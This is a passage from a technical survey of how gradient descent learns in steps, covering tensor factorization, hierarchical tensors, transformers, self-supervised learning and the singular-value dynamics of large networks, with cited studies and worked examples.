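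gets as close to $T$ as we like as $n$ grows. At $n = 100$ the distance is below 0.02, but each of the two pieces has a norm of about 100, while $T$ has a norm of only 1.73. Large pieces can nearly cancel, which perpendicular singular components cannot do.

### How fast a component grows

A tensor factorization represents an order-$N$ tensor as

$$W = \sum_{r=1}^R w_r^1\otimes w_r^2\otimes\cdots\otimes w_r^N,$$

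and gradient descent trains the vectors $w_r^n$. Each term is a component. Its norm $\sigma_r$, the product of its vectors' lengths, takes the place of a singular value. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, derived an equation for this norm.

Let $g_r = \langle\nabla\ell(W), \hat w_r^1\otimes\cdots\otimes\hat w_r^N\rangle$ be the gradient component, where the hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. Under gradient flow, the length of each vector changes at $-g_r$ times the product of the other lengths. The squared lengths within a component therefore all change at the same rate, $-2g_r\sigma_r$, and their differences stay constant. If the lengths start equal, each is always $\sigma_r^{1/N}$. Adding up the effects of the $N$ vectors gives

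$$\dot\sigma_r = -N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}g_r.$$

This is the singular-value equation for matrices, with the tensor's order in place of the depth. The size effect comes from multiplying trainable parts together. It does not depend on the singular value decomposition, because the derivation does not require the components to be orthogonal.

The assumptions are also weaker than for matrices. Balance means only that the vectors within each component have equal lengths, and the loss has to be differentiable and locally smooth, rather than analytic. If the squared lengths differ by up to $\epsilon$ and $g_r$ is negative, the growth rate lies between

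$$\frac{N|g_r|\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^{2/N}+\epsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N|g_r|\left(\sigma_r^{2/N}+\epsilon\right)^{N-1}.$$

The two bounds meet once $\sigma_r^{2/N}$ is much larger than $\epsilon$.

Unlike singular values, component norms depend on the weights, not just on the tensor. One component of norm 2 and two identical components of norm 1 give the same tensor. At order 2, both grow at the same total speed, $4|g|$. At order 3, the single component grows at $7.56|g|$ and the pair at $6|g|$. So at order 3 or higher, the tensor alone does not determine how it changes, even when the vectors in each component have equal lengths.

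### Completing tensors

Razin and Cohen tested tensor completion in 2020, in the same paper as their 2×2 counterexample to norm minimisation. In 2021, Razin and colleagues tested larger tensors and plotted the component norms. In every case, the factorization had enough components to represent any tensor of the given size.

| Year | Tensor | True rank | Independent numbers | Observed entries | Components |
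|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8×8×8 | 1 | 22 | 50 to 511 | 64 |
| 2020 | 8×8×8 | 3 | 66 | 150 to 511 | 64 |
| 2020 | 8×8×8×8 | 1 | 29 | 100 to 4,095 | 512 |
| 2020 | 8×8×8×8 | 3 | 87 | 300 to 4,095 | 512 |
| 2021 | 10×10×10 | 3 | 84 | 300 | 100 |
| 2021 | 10×10×10×10 | 5 | 185 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the 2020 experiments, the standard deviation of the starting weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.0001, with five random seeds for each value. Razin and Cohen compared the results with a baseline that fits the observed entries and leaves the hidden ones at zero. Tensor factorization tended to find low-rank tensors and reconstruct the target accurately, more so with smaller starting weights. Razin and Cohen estimated each rank as the smallest number of components that could reproduce the tensor with a mean squared error below $10^{-6}$, because computing the exact rank of a tensor is hard in general.

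In the 2021 experiments on a 10×10×10×10 tensor, the starting weights had standard deviations of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, which correspond to typical component norms of about 0.0006, 0.000001 and 0.00000006. With smaller starting weights, the components rose more clearly one after another and the reconstruction improved. When the starting weights were small enough, only five of the 1,000 components moved substantially away from zero, matching the target's rank. Results were similar with a different loss and with 2,000 random measurements in place of observed entries.

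In a follow-up paper, *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022) make a similar comparison and report a reconstruction error of 0.001 both for an order-3 tensor of rank 5 and for a rank-5 matrix completed at depth 3.

The curves support claim 1, that training sets an order of growth, for component norms as well as singular values. The runs from different starting scales are also consistent with claim 2, that this order determines which fit training reaches, because they shared the same observed entries and the same set of exact fits. These results do not support claim 3, that no static rule predicts the outcome. The static rule "choose the tensor of lowest rank" would predict the successful reconstructions. It also fits the runs in which Razin and colleagues revealed fewer entries and training found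 tensors of lower rank than the target.

*Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications*, a 2025 survey, describes two later studies by Hariz and colleagues on deep tensor factorizations. One found that deep versions of the factorization above tend towards low tensor rank. The other found that deep Tucker factorization, which joins the axes through a smaller core tensor, tends towards low multilinear rank. A tensor's multilinear rank is the list of ranks of the matrices obtained by flattening it along each axis in turn.

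### A path of rank-1 tensors

Razin and colleagues also proved that a small start can make the whole tensor follow a rank-1 path. They multiply a fixed balanced initialization by $\alpha$ and assume that one component has a head start. Its overlap with $-\nabla\ell(0)$, written $\gamma$, must be positive, and its vectors must be longer than those of every other component by a factor of more than

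$$\left(\frac{\|\nabla\ell(0)\|}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(N-2)}.$$

The proof uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It switches at an error smaller than the magnitude of every observed entry, so the gradient is constant near the origin. If the gradient stayed constant, a component of order 3 or more would reach infinity in finite time, like a singular value at depth 3 or more. The head start guarantees that the leading component would reach infinity first, even if another were perfectly aligned with the gradient. When the leading component reaches a fixed small size, the others are still of order $\alpha^N$.

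For small enough $\alpha$, the tensor then stays as close as we like to the path of a one-component factorization, up to any time or distance we choose. If all such paths converge uniformly to the same exact fit, training approaches that fit too. The theorem supports the mechanism behind claim 2 for the first component but does not cover later components.

The head-start condition is also hard to satisfy. In a 10×10×10×10 problem, a random component's overlap with the gradient is typically about 1% of the gradient's norm. To get the head start, its vectors would have to be ten times as long as the other components' vectors, which almost never happens with independent random weights. The theorem therefore does not explain the completion experiments, although their results look similar.

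### Learning several components in turn

*Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies the later components in a simpler setting, where every entry of the order-4 target is visible. The target is a sum of components with perpendicular directions $e_i$ and strengths $a_i$. Such a tensor does have a close counterpart of the singular value decomposition.

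Their model divides each term by its vector's squared length, giving $w\otimes w\otimes w\otimes w/\|w\|^2$. With this scaling, a small component grows exponentially once it aligns with a target direction, like a singular value at depth 2. The growth law therefore depends on the tensor's parametrization as well as its order.

Early in training, a component turns towards the direction with the largest $a_i\hat w_i^2$, where $\hat w_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate of $w$ scaled to length 1. Suppose two targets have strengths 1.2 and 1, and a component starts with squared coordinates 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.48 and 0.6, so the component turns towards the weaker target. In a matrix, the power-iteration effect would eventually turn it towards the stronger one. For tensors, the strongest target is learned first only if some component starts close enough to it, which becomes likely when there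 are many randomly initialized components.

Ge and colleagues trained 50 components, from a starting norm of $10^{-15}$, to fit a target with five components, each 1.2 times as strong as the next. In five runs, gradient descent learned the target components from strongest to weakest. Ge and colleagues also proved that a modified gradient flow can recover any target of this kind, using a number of components polynomial in the dimension, as long as the error tolerance is not extremely small. The modified flow adds a small weight penalty, which keeps fitted components in place, and restarts the components that are still small partway through each stage. The proof does not cover ordinary gradient flow, although the modified version is close to it.

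The 2026 paper *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* gives another greedy description for diagonal tensors, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero.

### When a component splits

Learning can depart from this pattern when the target's components are not perpendicular. Ge and colleagues ran greedy low-rank learning on a 10×10×10×10 target of rank 5. They then trained 50 components together from a starting norm of $10^{-60}$ and measured the distance from this run to the greedy algorithm's stopping points.

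The two paths separated after the first direction was fitted. At the second drop in the loss, around step 450, some components that were already large grew further. Two of them had pointed in the same direction at step 400, with a correlation of 1, but had split into different directions by step 550, when their correlation was 0.48. The same pattern appeared in a moderately larger model, with 1,000 components, and a smaller starting norm of $10^{-100}$.

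Parallel columns can also separate in a factorized matrix, but the singular value decomposition regroups them into perpendicular pieces, so their separation appears as a new singular value rising from near zero. A general tensor cannot be regrouped this way. In this example the loss still falls in steps, but a step does not necessarily mean that a new component has started to grow. Claim 1 therefore applies only partly to tensors. The experiment cannot test claim 2 because every entry is visible.

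### Tensors as neural networks

A tensor factorization is also a nonlinear neural network. A black-and-white image of 100×100 pixels corresponds to one entry of an order-10,000 tensor with two positions along each axis, and that entry holds the image's label. The training images correspond to the observed entries. To compute an entry, the network uses the pixel values to select one number from each of a component's vectors, multiplies those numbers together, and adds the products over all components. This network is a convolutional arithmetic circuit with one hidden layer, whose width is the number of components.

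Razin and colleagues tested whether models of low tensor rank can fit real images. They converted MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to black and white and fitted models that separate one class from the rest. Rank-1 models, with about 1,568 parameters for 60,000 training images, fitted the real data accurately but did little better than a constant prediction on random images or shuffled labels. Because they imposed the rank, this result is evidence about the data, not about whether gradient descent tends toward low rank.

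### Adding a hierarchy

Tensor rank doesn't depend on the order of the axes, so it doesn't reflect which pixels are neighbours. Hierarchical tensor factorization combines the axes along a tree. With four axes, it might first combine 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, then combine the two results. The corresponding convolutional network has several hidden layers, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* shows that the number of components at each level of the tree equals the width of a hidden layer.

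Each branching point of the tree has its own local components, made of one weight vector from that point and one from each of its branches. Razin and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if these vectors start with equal lengths, the norm of a local component follows

$$\dot\sigma = -L\sigma^{2-2/L}\langle\nabla\ell(W), C\rangle,$$

where $L$ is the number of branches plus one and $C$ is the tensor that the local component would produce if it had norm 1 and were the only one at its branching point. In a binary tree, $L = 3$, so the power is always 4/3. An ordinary tensor factorization of order 16 has a power of 15/8.

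The analogous rank, called hierarchical rank, is a list of matrix ranks, one for each group of inputs in the tree. To compute each one, we flatten the tensor into a matrix whose rows correspond to that group and whose columns correspond to all the other inputs. For four black-and-white pixels grouped as above, a function that returns 1 when pixels 1 and 2 match, and 0 otherwise, gives rank 1 for the group {1, 2}. If the function instead compares pixels 1 and 3, the rank is 2, because the two groups now depend on each other. In an image network, low hierarchical rank therefore means weak dependence between distant regions.

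In an order-4 completion experiment where every rank in the list was 5, the local component norms again rose in steps, and the reconstruction error was 0.005. Razin and colleagues did not prove that training minimises hierarchical rank. There may not even be a single lowest hierarchical rank, since neither (2, 5) nor (5, 2) is lower than the other. This makes a static rule harder to state, but it does not establish claim 3, because a rule could weight the ranks in the list.

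The tendency towards local dependence may also affect ordinary convolutional networks, which often struggle when a task depends on distant parts of an image. Razin and colleagues added a penalty designed to encourage high hierarchical rank, and it significantly improved two standard image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, on such tasks. Since the architecture stayed the same, the usual explanation, that it cannot represent such dependence well, cannot fully account for the earlier poor performance. However, the improvement does not show that the growth of local components was responsible for that performance.

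## Do nonlinear and large networks learn in the same steps?

The layers of a linear network multiply into a single matrix, so its singular values describe what the whole network has learned. A nonlinear network has no such matrix, so theorists have looked for steps in other quantities, such as the number of neurons a network effectively uses, and have proved that steps occur in some small networks. In large networks, researchers mostly plot the singular values of individual layers. These values grow unequally, but it is much less clear whether they rise one after another or whether their order affects what the network learns.

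### Units in place of singular values

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a filter in a convolutional layer, or an attention head in a transformer. Each unit has incoming weights $u_i$, which determine what it responds to, and outgoing weights $v_i$, which determine what it contributes to the next layer.

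If two units have the same weights, they receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout gradient flow. A layer of 100 units in which 99 are identical can therefore compute only what a layer of two units can. A unit with zero weights also stays at zero if zero incoming weights give zero output. ReLU units output zero whenever their input is negative, and if the weights of two such units are positive multiples of each other, they remain so.

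A point where a narrow network would stop training is also a point of zero gradient for a wider network. For example, we can take the best fit with one unit and add 99 units with zero weights. Under mild conditions, such a point is a saddle if the wider network can fit the data better. A wide network therefore has a series of saddles, with one effective unit, two effective units and so on. The network learns in steps if training leaves each saddle along a path that adds only a few effective units.

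These facts about the loss hold at any depth, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyse the training path only for two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments. If a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights, the data determine the order of the learning steps. All units turn towards the strongest singular direction of the input-output correlations, as in the linear networks above.

If the output is quadratic in the incoming weights, differences between the units' starting weights create the steps. This happens in a simplified form of attention, where two sets of incoming weights multiply each other. A unit's weight $v$ grows roughly according to $\dot v = v^2$, so $1/v(t) = 1/v(0) - t$. Suppose two units are trained on the same data and start at 0.01 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at 0.083. If both start 100 times smaller, the second is only at 0.0009 when the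 first reaches 1.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve, while adding heads to the simplified attention model shortened the plateaus because the largest starting values were closer together. When the data's singular values were made equal, the linear network lost every plateau except the initial one, but the attention model's plateaus only became shorter. Both models therefore have a counterpart to Claim 1, that singular values grow in an order set by training, but the timing in the attention model depends partly on random starting weights.

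The theory also predicts when a network should not learn in steps. The tanh function is almost linear near zero, so a tanh layer with tiny weights soon becomes nearly rank 1. But $\tanh(2x)$ is not a multiple of $\tanh(x)$, so a rank-1 tanh layer isn't equivalent to a single unit, and no mechanism moves training towards the one-unit saddle. One singular value can therefore grow before the others without stepwise learning.

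### What is proved for deeper networks

Proofs for two-layer nonlinear networks mostly assume special training data, such as perpendicular inputs. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* studies Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on only a few input coordinates. For one class of these targets, and with some technical changes to SGD, it proves that training finds the relevant coordinates in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle. The predicted training time depends on the target's "leap", roughly the largest number of new coordinates the network must learn at once. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a bias towards simple features without assuming specially structured data, but does not identify the features explicitly.

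For deeper networks, most of the theory covers the beginning of training. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, build on their earlier proofs for homogeneous networks, such as $L$-layer ReLU networks without biases, in which scaling all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. If the weights start at a small scale $\delta$, they stay small for a time proportional to $1/\delta^{L-2}$ while their directions settle. The first plateau of a deep linear network follows the same power law. At depth 4, making the starting weights 10 times smaller makes this phase about 100 times longer. The network then leaves the origin and approaches a saddle at which some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights.

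The new theorem shows that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, the weights of the inactive neurons stay small for a long time and again settle in direction. In experiments, gradient descent then left the saddle and approached another with more active neurons. Kumar and Haupt could not prove that this happens, and they say that saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training remain an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

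They also turn the idea into a training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, which starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron in a chosen direction, and repeats. Like greedy low-rank learning, it shows that building a solution in steps can work, but not that ordinary gradient descent always takes the same steps.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks escape the saddle at the origin. In the direction of fastest escape, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ exceeds all the others by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$. The guaranteed factor is therefore only 2 at layer 16, whereas in a linear network one singular value dominates almost completely. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that training then passes through further saddles.

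### Gradual rank increase in transformers

In an attention head, the key matrix $W_K$ and query matrix $W_Q$ determine which parts of the input the head combines, and the value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ determine what it passes on. The head's computation depends on these matrices only through the products $W_KW_Q^{\top}$ and $W_VW_O^{\top}$, so each pair resembles a two-layer factorization inside a nonlinear network.

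Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that this leads to stepwise learning when all four matrices are diagonal and only the attention weights are trained. Their theorem applies to any smooth network whose output depends on its trained weights only through products $u_iv_i$. While the weights are tiny, $u_i + v_i$ grows approximately like $e^{g_it}$, where $g_i$ depends on the loss gradient. As the starting scale $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the length of each plateau is proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and at most one new product becomes appreciable when the plateau ends. In a diagonal transformer, this raises the rank of one of the two matrix products in one head by at most one.

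The proof covers every stage, but it assumes that no two products become active at the same time, that training settles at a strict local minimum for the active weights, and that small disturbances don't change where it settles. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions on a single diagonal attention head. The theorem excludes ReLU, and losses such as cross-entropy when they drive the weights towards infinity.

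The larger experiments went outside these limits. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using full matrices, cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer. They subtracted each product's initial value from its current value and measured the difference's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank generally rose during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial matrix. It rose less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

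Stable rank is a poor measure for counting steps, because small components barely affect it. If singular values of 4, 2 and 1 appear in turn, stable rank goes from 1 to 1.25 and then 1.31. A gradual rise therefore shows that more directions became important, but not that they appeared one at a time.

Changing the starting scale gives a better test. In a six-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights made the order of growth clearer and the final change lower in rank. The path and the endpoint changed together, as claim 2 predicts if the order of growth decides which fit training reaches. But the starting scale can affect the endpoint in other ways, and a static rule that includes the starting weights could still predict the endpoint.

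### Steps in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In one such method, Barlow Twins, the network turns two random crops of the same image into two lists of $d$ numbers, called embeddings. The loss is lower when each number agrees between crops and the numbers don't duplicate one another.

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified version for a single weight matrix $W$. The loss is

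$$\left\|W\Gamma W^{\top} - I\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures which input features stay correlated between crops. If $W$ starts small and aligned with the top eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, each eigenvalue of $W\Gamma W^{\top}$ follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to 1. The rise comes at about

$$\tau_j = \frac{-\ln\left(s_j(0)^2\gamma_j\right)}{8\gamma_j},$$

where $\gamma_j$ is an eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ and $s_j(0)$ is the starting singular value of $W$. For $\gamma = 4$, 2 and 1 and $s_j(0) = 0.001$, the rises come at times 0.39, 0.82 and 1.73. The steps don't require a second layer here, because the loss already contains $W$ twice.

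In a linear model trained on 500 pairs of image crops with 10-dimensional embeddings, the measured times and eigenvalues closely matched the predictions. The loss fell by about 1 at each step. The model's initialization was random rather than aligned, but Simon and colleagues informally derive why a small random initialization behaves almost like an aligned one.

Many matrices reach zero loss in this problem, so the order of growth can affect the result. Suppose the embedding is a single number and $\Gamma$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. An exact fit then satisfies $2w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. Under gradient flow, $w_1$ grows in proportion to the square of $w_2$. If both start at 0.001, training ends near (0.71, 0.03). If $w_1$ instead starts at $10^{-9}$, $w_2$ grows large first and training ends near (0.001, 1). Both runs have the same set of exact fits, so the example supports claim 2. It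 doesn't support claim 3, that no static rule predicts the outcome, because the relation between $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives both endpoints. If the starting weights are scaled toward zero with their ratios fixed, an even simpler rule is to choose the exact fit with the smallest norm. Simon and colleagues prove that this fit is the solution with the top eigenvectors.

They then trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, with three self-supervised methods. From small starting weights, the eigenvalues of the embeddings rose in clear steps. With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the eigenvalues still moved from a low band to a high one, though sometimes a few at a time. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

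These measurements are unusually informative for a nonlinear network because they describe its outputs rather than one layer's weights. But the theory's predictions of what a ResNet would learn were poor when based on the network at initialization. Even with information from the trained network, the predicted embeddings captured only a little over half of the space spanned by the real ones.

### What a layer's singular values can hide

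Most measurements in large networks concern the weights of individual layers, which are a less direct guide to the learned function. For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 1 and 1, and an effective rank of 2. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the layer's effective rank falls to 1.36. The same rescaling in a linear network would leave the product matrix unchanged.

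A nonlinear layer can also gain a neuron without gaining a nonzero singular value. ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respond to three different combinations of inputs, but their weight matrix has rank 2. If training adds the third neuron after the other two, the network can compute something new with no increase in rank.

Random starting weights can also hide a learned component in the singular values. Suppose a 1,000×1,000 layer starts with independent random weights whose singular values range from about 0 to 2, and training adds one component of strength $s$ in an unrelated direction. Random-matrix theory predicts that the largest singular value will be about $s + 1/s$ if $s$ is above 1 and will otherwise stay at about 2, so a component of strength 0.9 would be invisible in the spectrum. In real training, the component's direction depends on the starting weights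 because the gradient does. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) has to account for this dependence even when calculating the spectra of deep linear networks.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues avoid much of this problem by subtracting the initial weights, but their results are not directly comparable with measurements of the whole matrix. For example, if components of strength 99 are added to the 100×100 identity matrix along two of its singular directions, one at a time, the rank of the change rises from zero to one to two, while the rank of the whole matrix stays at 100.

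| Components added | Rank of the change | Effective rank of the whole matrix | Entropy of the singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 19.7 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 13.5 | 2.61 |

The rank of the change rises while the effective rank of the layer falls, so reports of "rank increase" and "rank minimization" can describe the same training run.

### Image, speech and language models

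Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, measured whole weight matrices in four kinds of network: a convolutional network classifying images, a UNet generating them, an LSTM recognising speech, and a transformer modelling language. They mostly used training settings from earlier work. In all four, the larger singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank of most matrices fell. (Their "effective rank" is the entropy in the last column of the table, which they also divide by the matrix's rank.)

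The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* extends this work and adds evidence from language models with up to 3 billion parameters. It also reports that removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the final layer left the loss close to that of the full network. This suggests that the larger components contain most of what the network uses, although half the singular values is still many more than the few that remain in a matrix completion experiment.

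The equations for linear networks probably don't explain these curves. Those equations require neighbouring layers to have matching singular vectors, but Yunis and colleagues found little alignment at the start of training. The thesis describes only a weak signal of alignment in the top directions, which appears and then fades. The curves therefore resemble those of linear networks in shape, but may have a different cause.

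Their random-label experiment compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. The middle layers had lower effective rank with correct labels. In the thesis, this held for a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, though the LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly. So low rank accompanies learning a real pattern. But changing the labels also changes which functions fit the data, and random labels may simply need more directions. The experiment cannot test claim 2, and a rule that chooses the lowest-rank fit would predict a similar difference.

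Stronger weight decay, an explicit penalty, lowered the rank in all four kinds of network, though too much of it shrank all the weights towards zero. Yunis and colleagues also found low rank in one small transformer trained without weight decay on 90% of the possible examples, so weight decay is not always necessary.

That transformer was learning modular addition, a common test for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. When it was trained with weight decay on 30% of the examples, the fall in rank coincided with the sudden improvement. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found a different order on two language-like tasks, where the top singular values of a query matrix were still close together when the network began to generalize and separated mainly afterwards, as weight decay continued.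 On a task involving nested brackets, the first three started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. In one run, the first was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001 by step 20,000. Without weight decay, they stayed close together. The separation cannot have caused the improvement in these tasks, because the improvement came first.

### When the spectrum settles before the weights

*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion during training. It divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which leaves only the shape of the spectrum. This shape settled long before the weights did. In the smaller GPT-2 model, it changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. After that, both the shape and the loss changed much more slowly. The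 same pattern appeared with the Muon optimizer.

This differs from the linear case, in which the singular vectors settle while the singular values are tiny, and the values then rise one after another. If a language model's spectrum keeps roughly the same shape while its weights keep moving, much of the later change must be in the singular vectors or the overall scale. In the thesis, the top singular vectors also stabilise early, so the later rotation may be mostly among the smaller components.

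However, a few singular values could keep rising late in training even after the spectrum has "settled" by the measure Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used. They compared spectra using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two spectra have exactly the same shape. If one of 1,000 equal singular values grows fivefold, the cosine similarity between the old and new spectra is still 0.992.

Part of the stability may also arise because weights often grow during training, and a step of fixed size changes the shape of a matrix less when its norm is larger. For a one-layer, one-head transformer, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that the change in shape per step is at most proportional to the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. Their theorem assumes that the weights keep growing and that the smallest singular value stays above a fixed fraction of the largest, so it does not describe a matrix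 collapsing to low rank.

A smooth loss curve may hide ordered growth, as in the very large linear networks described earlier. Suppose a depth-2 linear network has targets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every singular value starts at 0.000001. By the formula for the fully observed case, the second singular value finishes most of its rise just before the third begins, but the third and fourth overlap. Around the hundredth, more than 50 are rising at once. They still reach half their targets in strict order, while the loss falls smoothly. A language model may learn a similarly long list of components. But a network with no separate steps could produce the same smooth curve, so we cannot tell from the loss alone which is happening.

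### How much noise can explain

Unequal growth can occur even when the data favour no direction. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived an equation for singular values under SGD that treats the noise from random batches as equally strong in every direction. Besides the usual gradient term, it contains a repulsion between singular values. The push on $\sigma_k$ from $\sigma_j$ is proportional to

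$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_j^2}.$$

Noise drives close singular values apart even if the gradient is zero. For singular values of 1.1 and 1, the upward push on the larger is 5.2 and the downward push on the smaller is 4.8. For 2 and 1, the pushes are only 0.67 and 0.33.

Adding independent noise to a layer of independent random weights gives another random matrix with larger entries. Once the variance of the entries has quadrupled, singular values of 2 and 1 have typically become 4 and 2. The larger one has grown by more, but the effective rank is unchanged. So faster growth of the larger singular values in plots from large networks is, on its own, weak evidence for a learning mechanism. The fall in effective rank that Yunis and colleagues measured is stronger evidence, because this kind of noise would not produce it.

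Olsen and colleagues tested their equation on GPT-2, a vision transformer and a fully connected network. In one layer of the fully connected network, forecasts that also used gradient information followed the top eight singular values well at first, but diverged from them after about batch 300. Olsen and colleagues suspect that the real noise is stronger in some directions than in others. If so, noise could also help lower the effective rank, and its effect would be harder to separate from that of the average gradient.

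### Experiments that change the path

Few experiments in large networks change the training path and then check the endpoint, though one in the thesis comes close. The experimenters copied a partly trained network and finished training the copies with the data in different orders. If they made the copies late enough, the finished networks shared their top singular vectors, and averaging their weights gave another network with low loss. Copies made too early had neither property. The architecture and training data were the same throughout, so the early part of the path affected which group of solutions the copies reached. But the experiment did not change the order in which singular values grew, so it is stronger evidence for path dependence than for the specific mechanism in claim 2.

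*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) intervenes on the spectrum with an explicit penalty that favours low-rank weights, which strengthened the low-rank tendency, especially when training data were scarce. The paper acknowledges that this does not establish that falling rank causes generalization, and that the results need repeating with more random seeds. The penalty also changes the loss, so even a clear causal effect would not show what gradient descent does without it.

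The thesis tries the opposite intervention, modifying gradient descent so that networks learn features they would otherwise neglect. This helped overcome misleading correlations in simple settings. But on a harder test with unfamiliar images, combining networks trained this way did not appear to work better than combining ordinary networks trained from different random starts.
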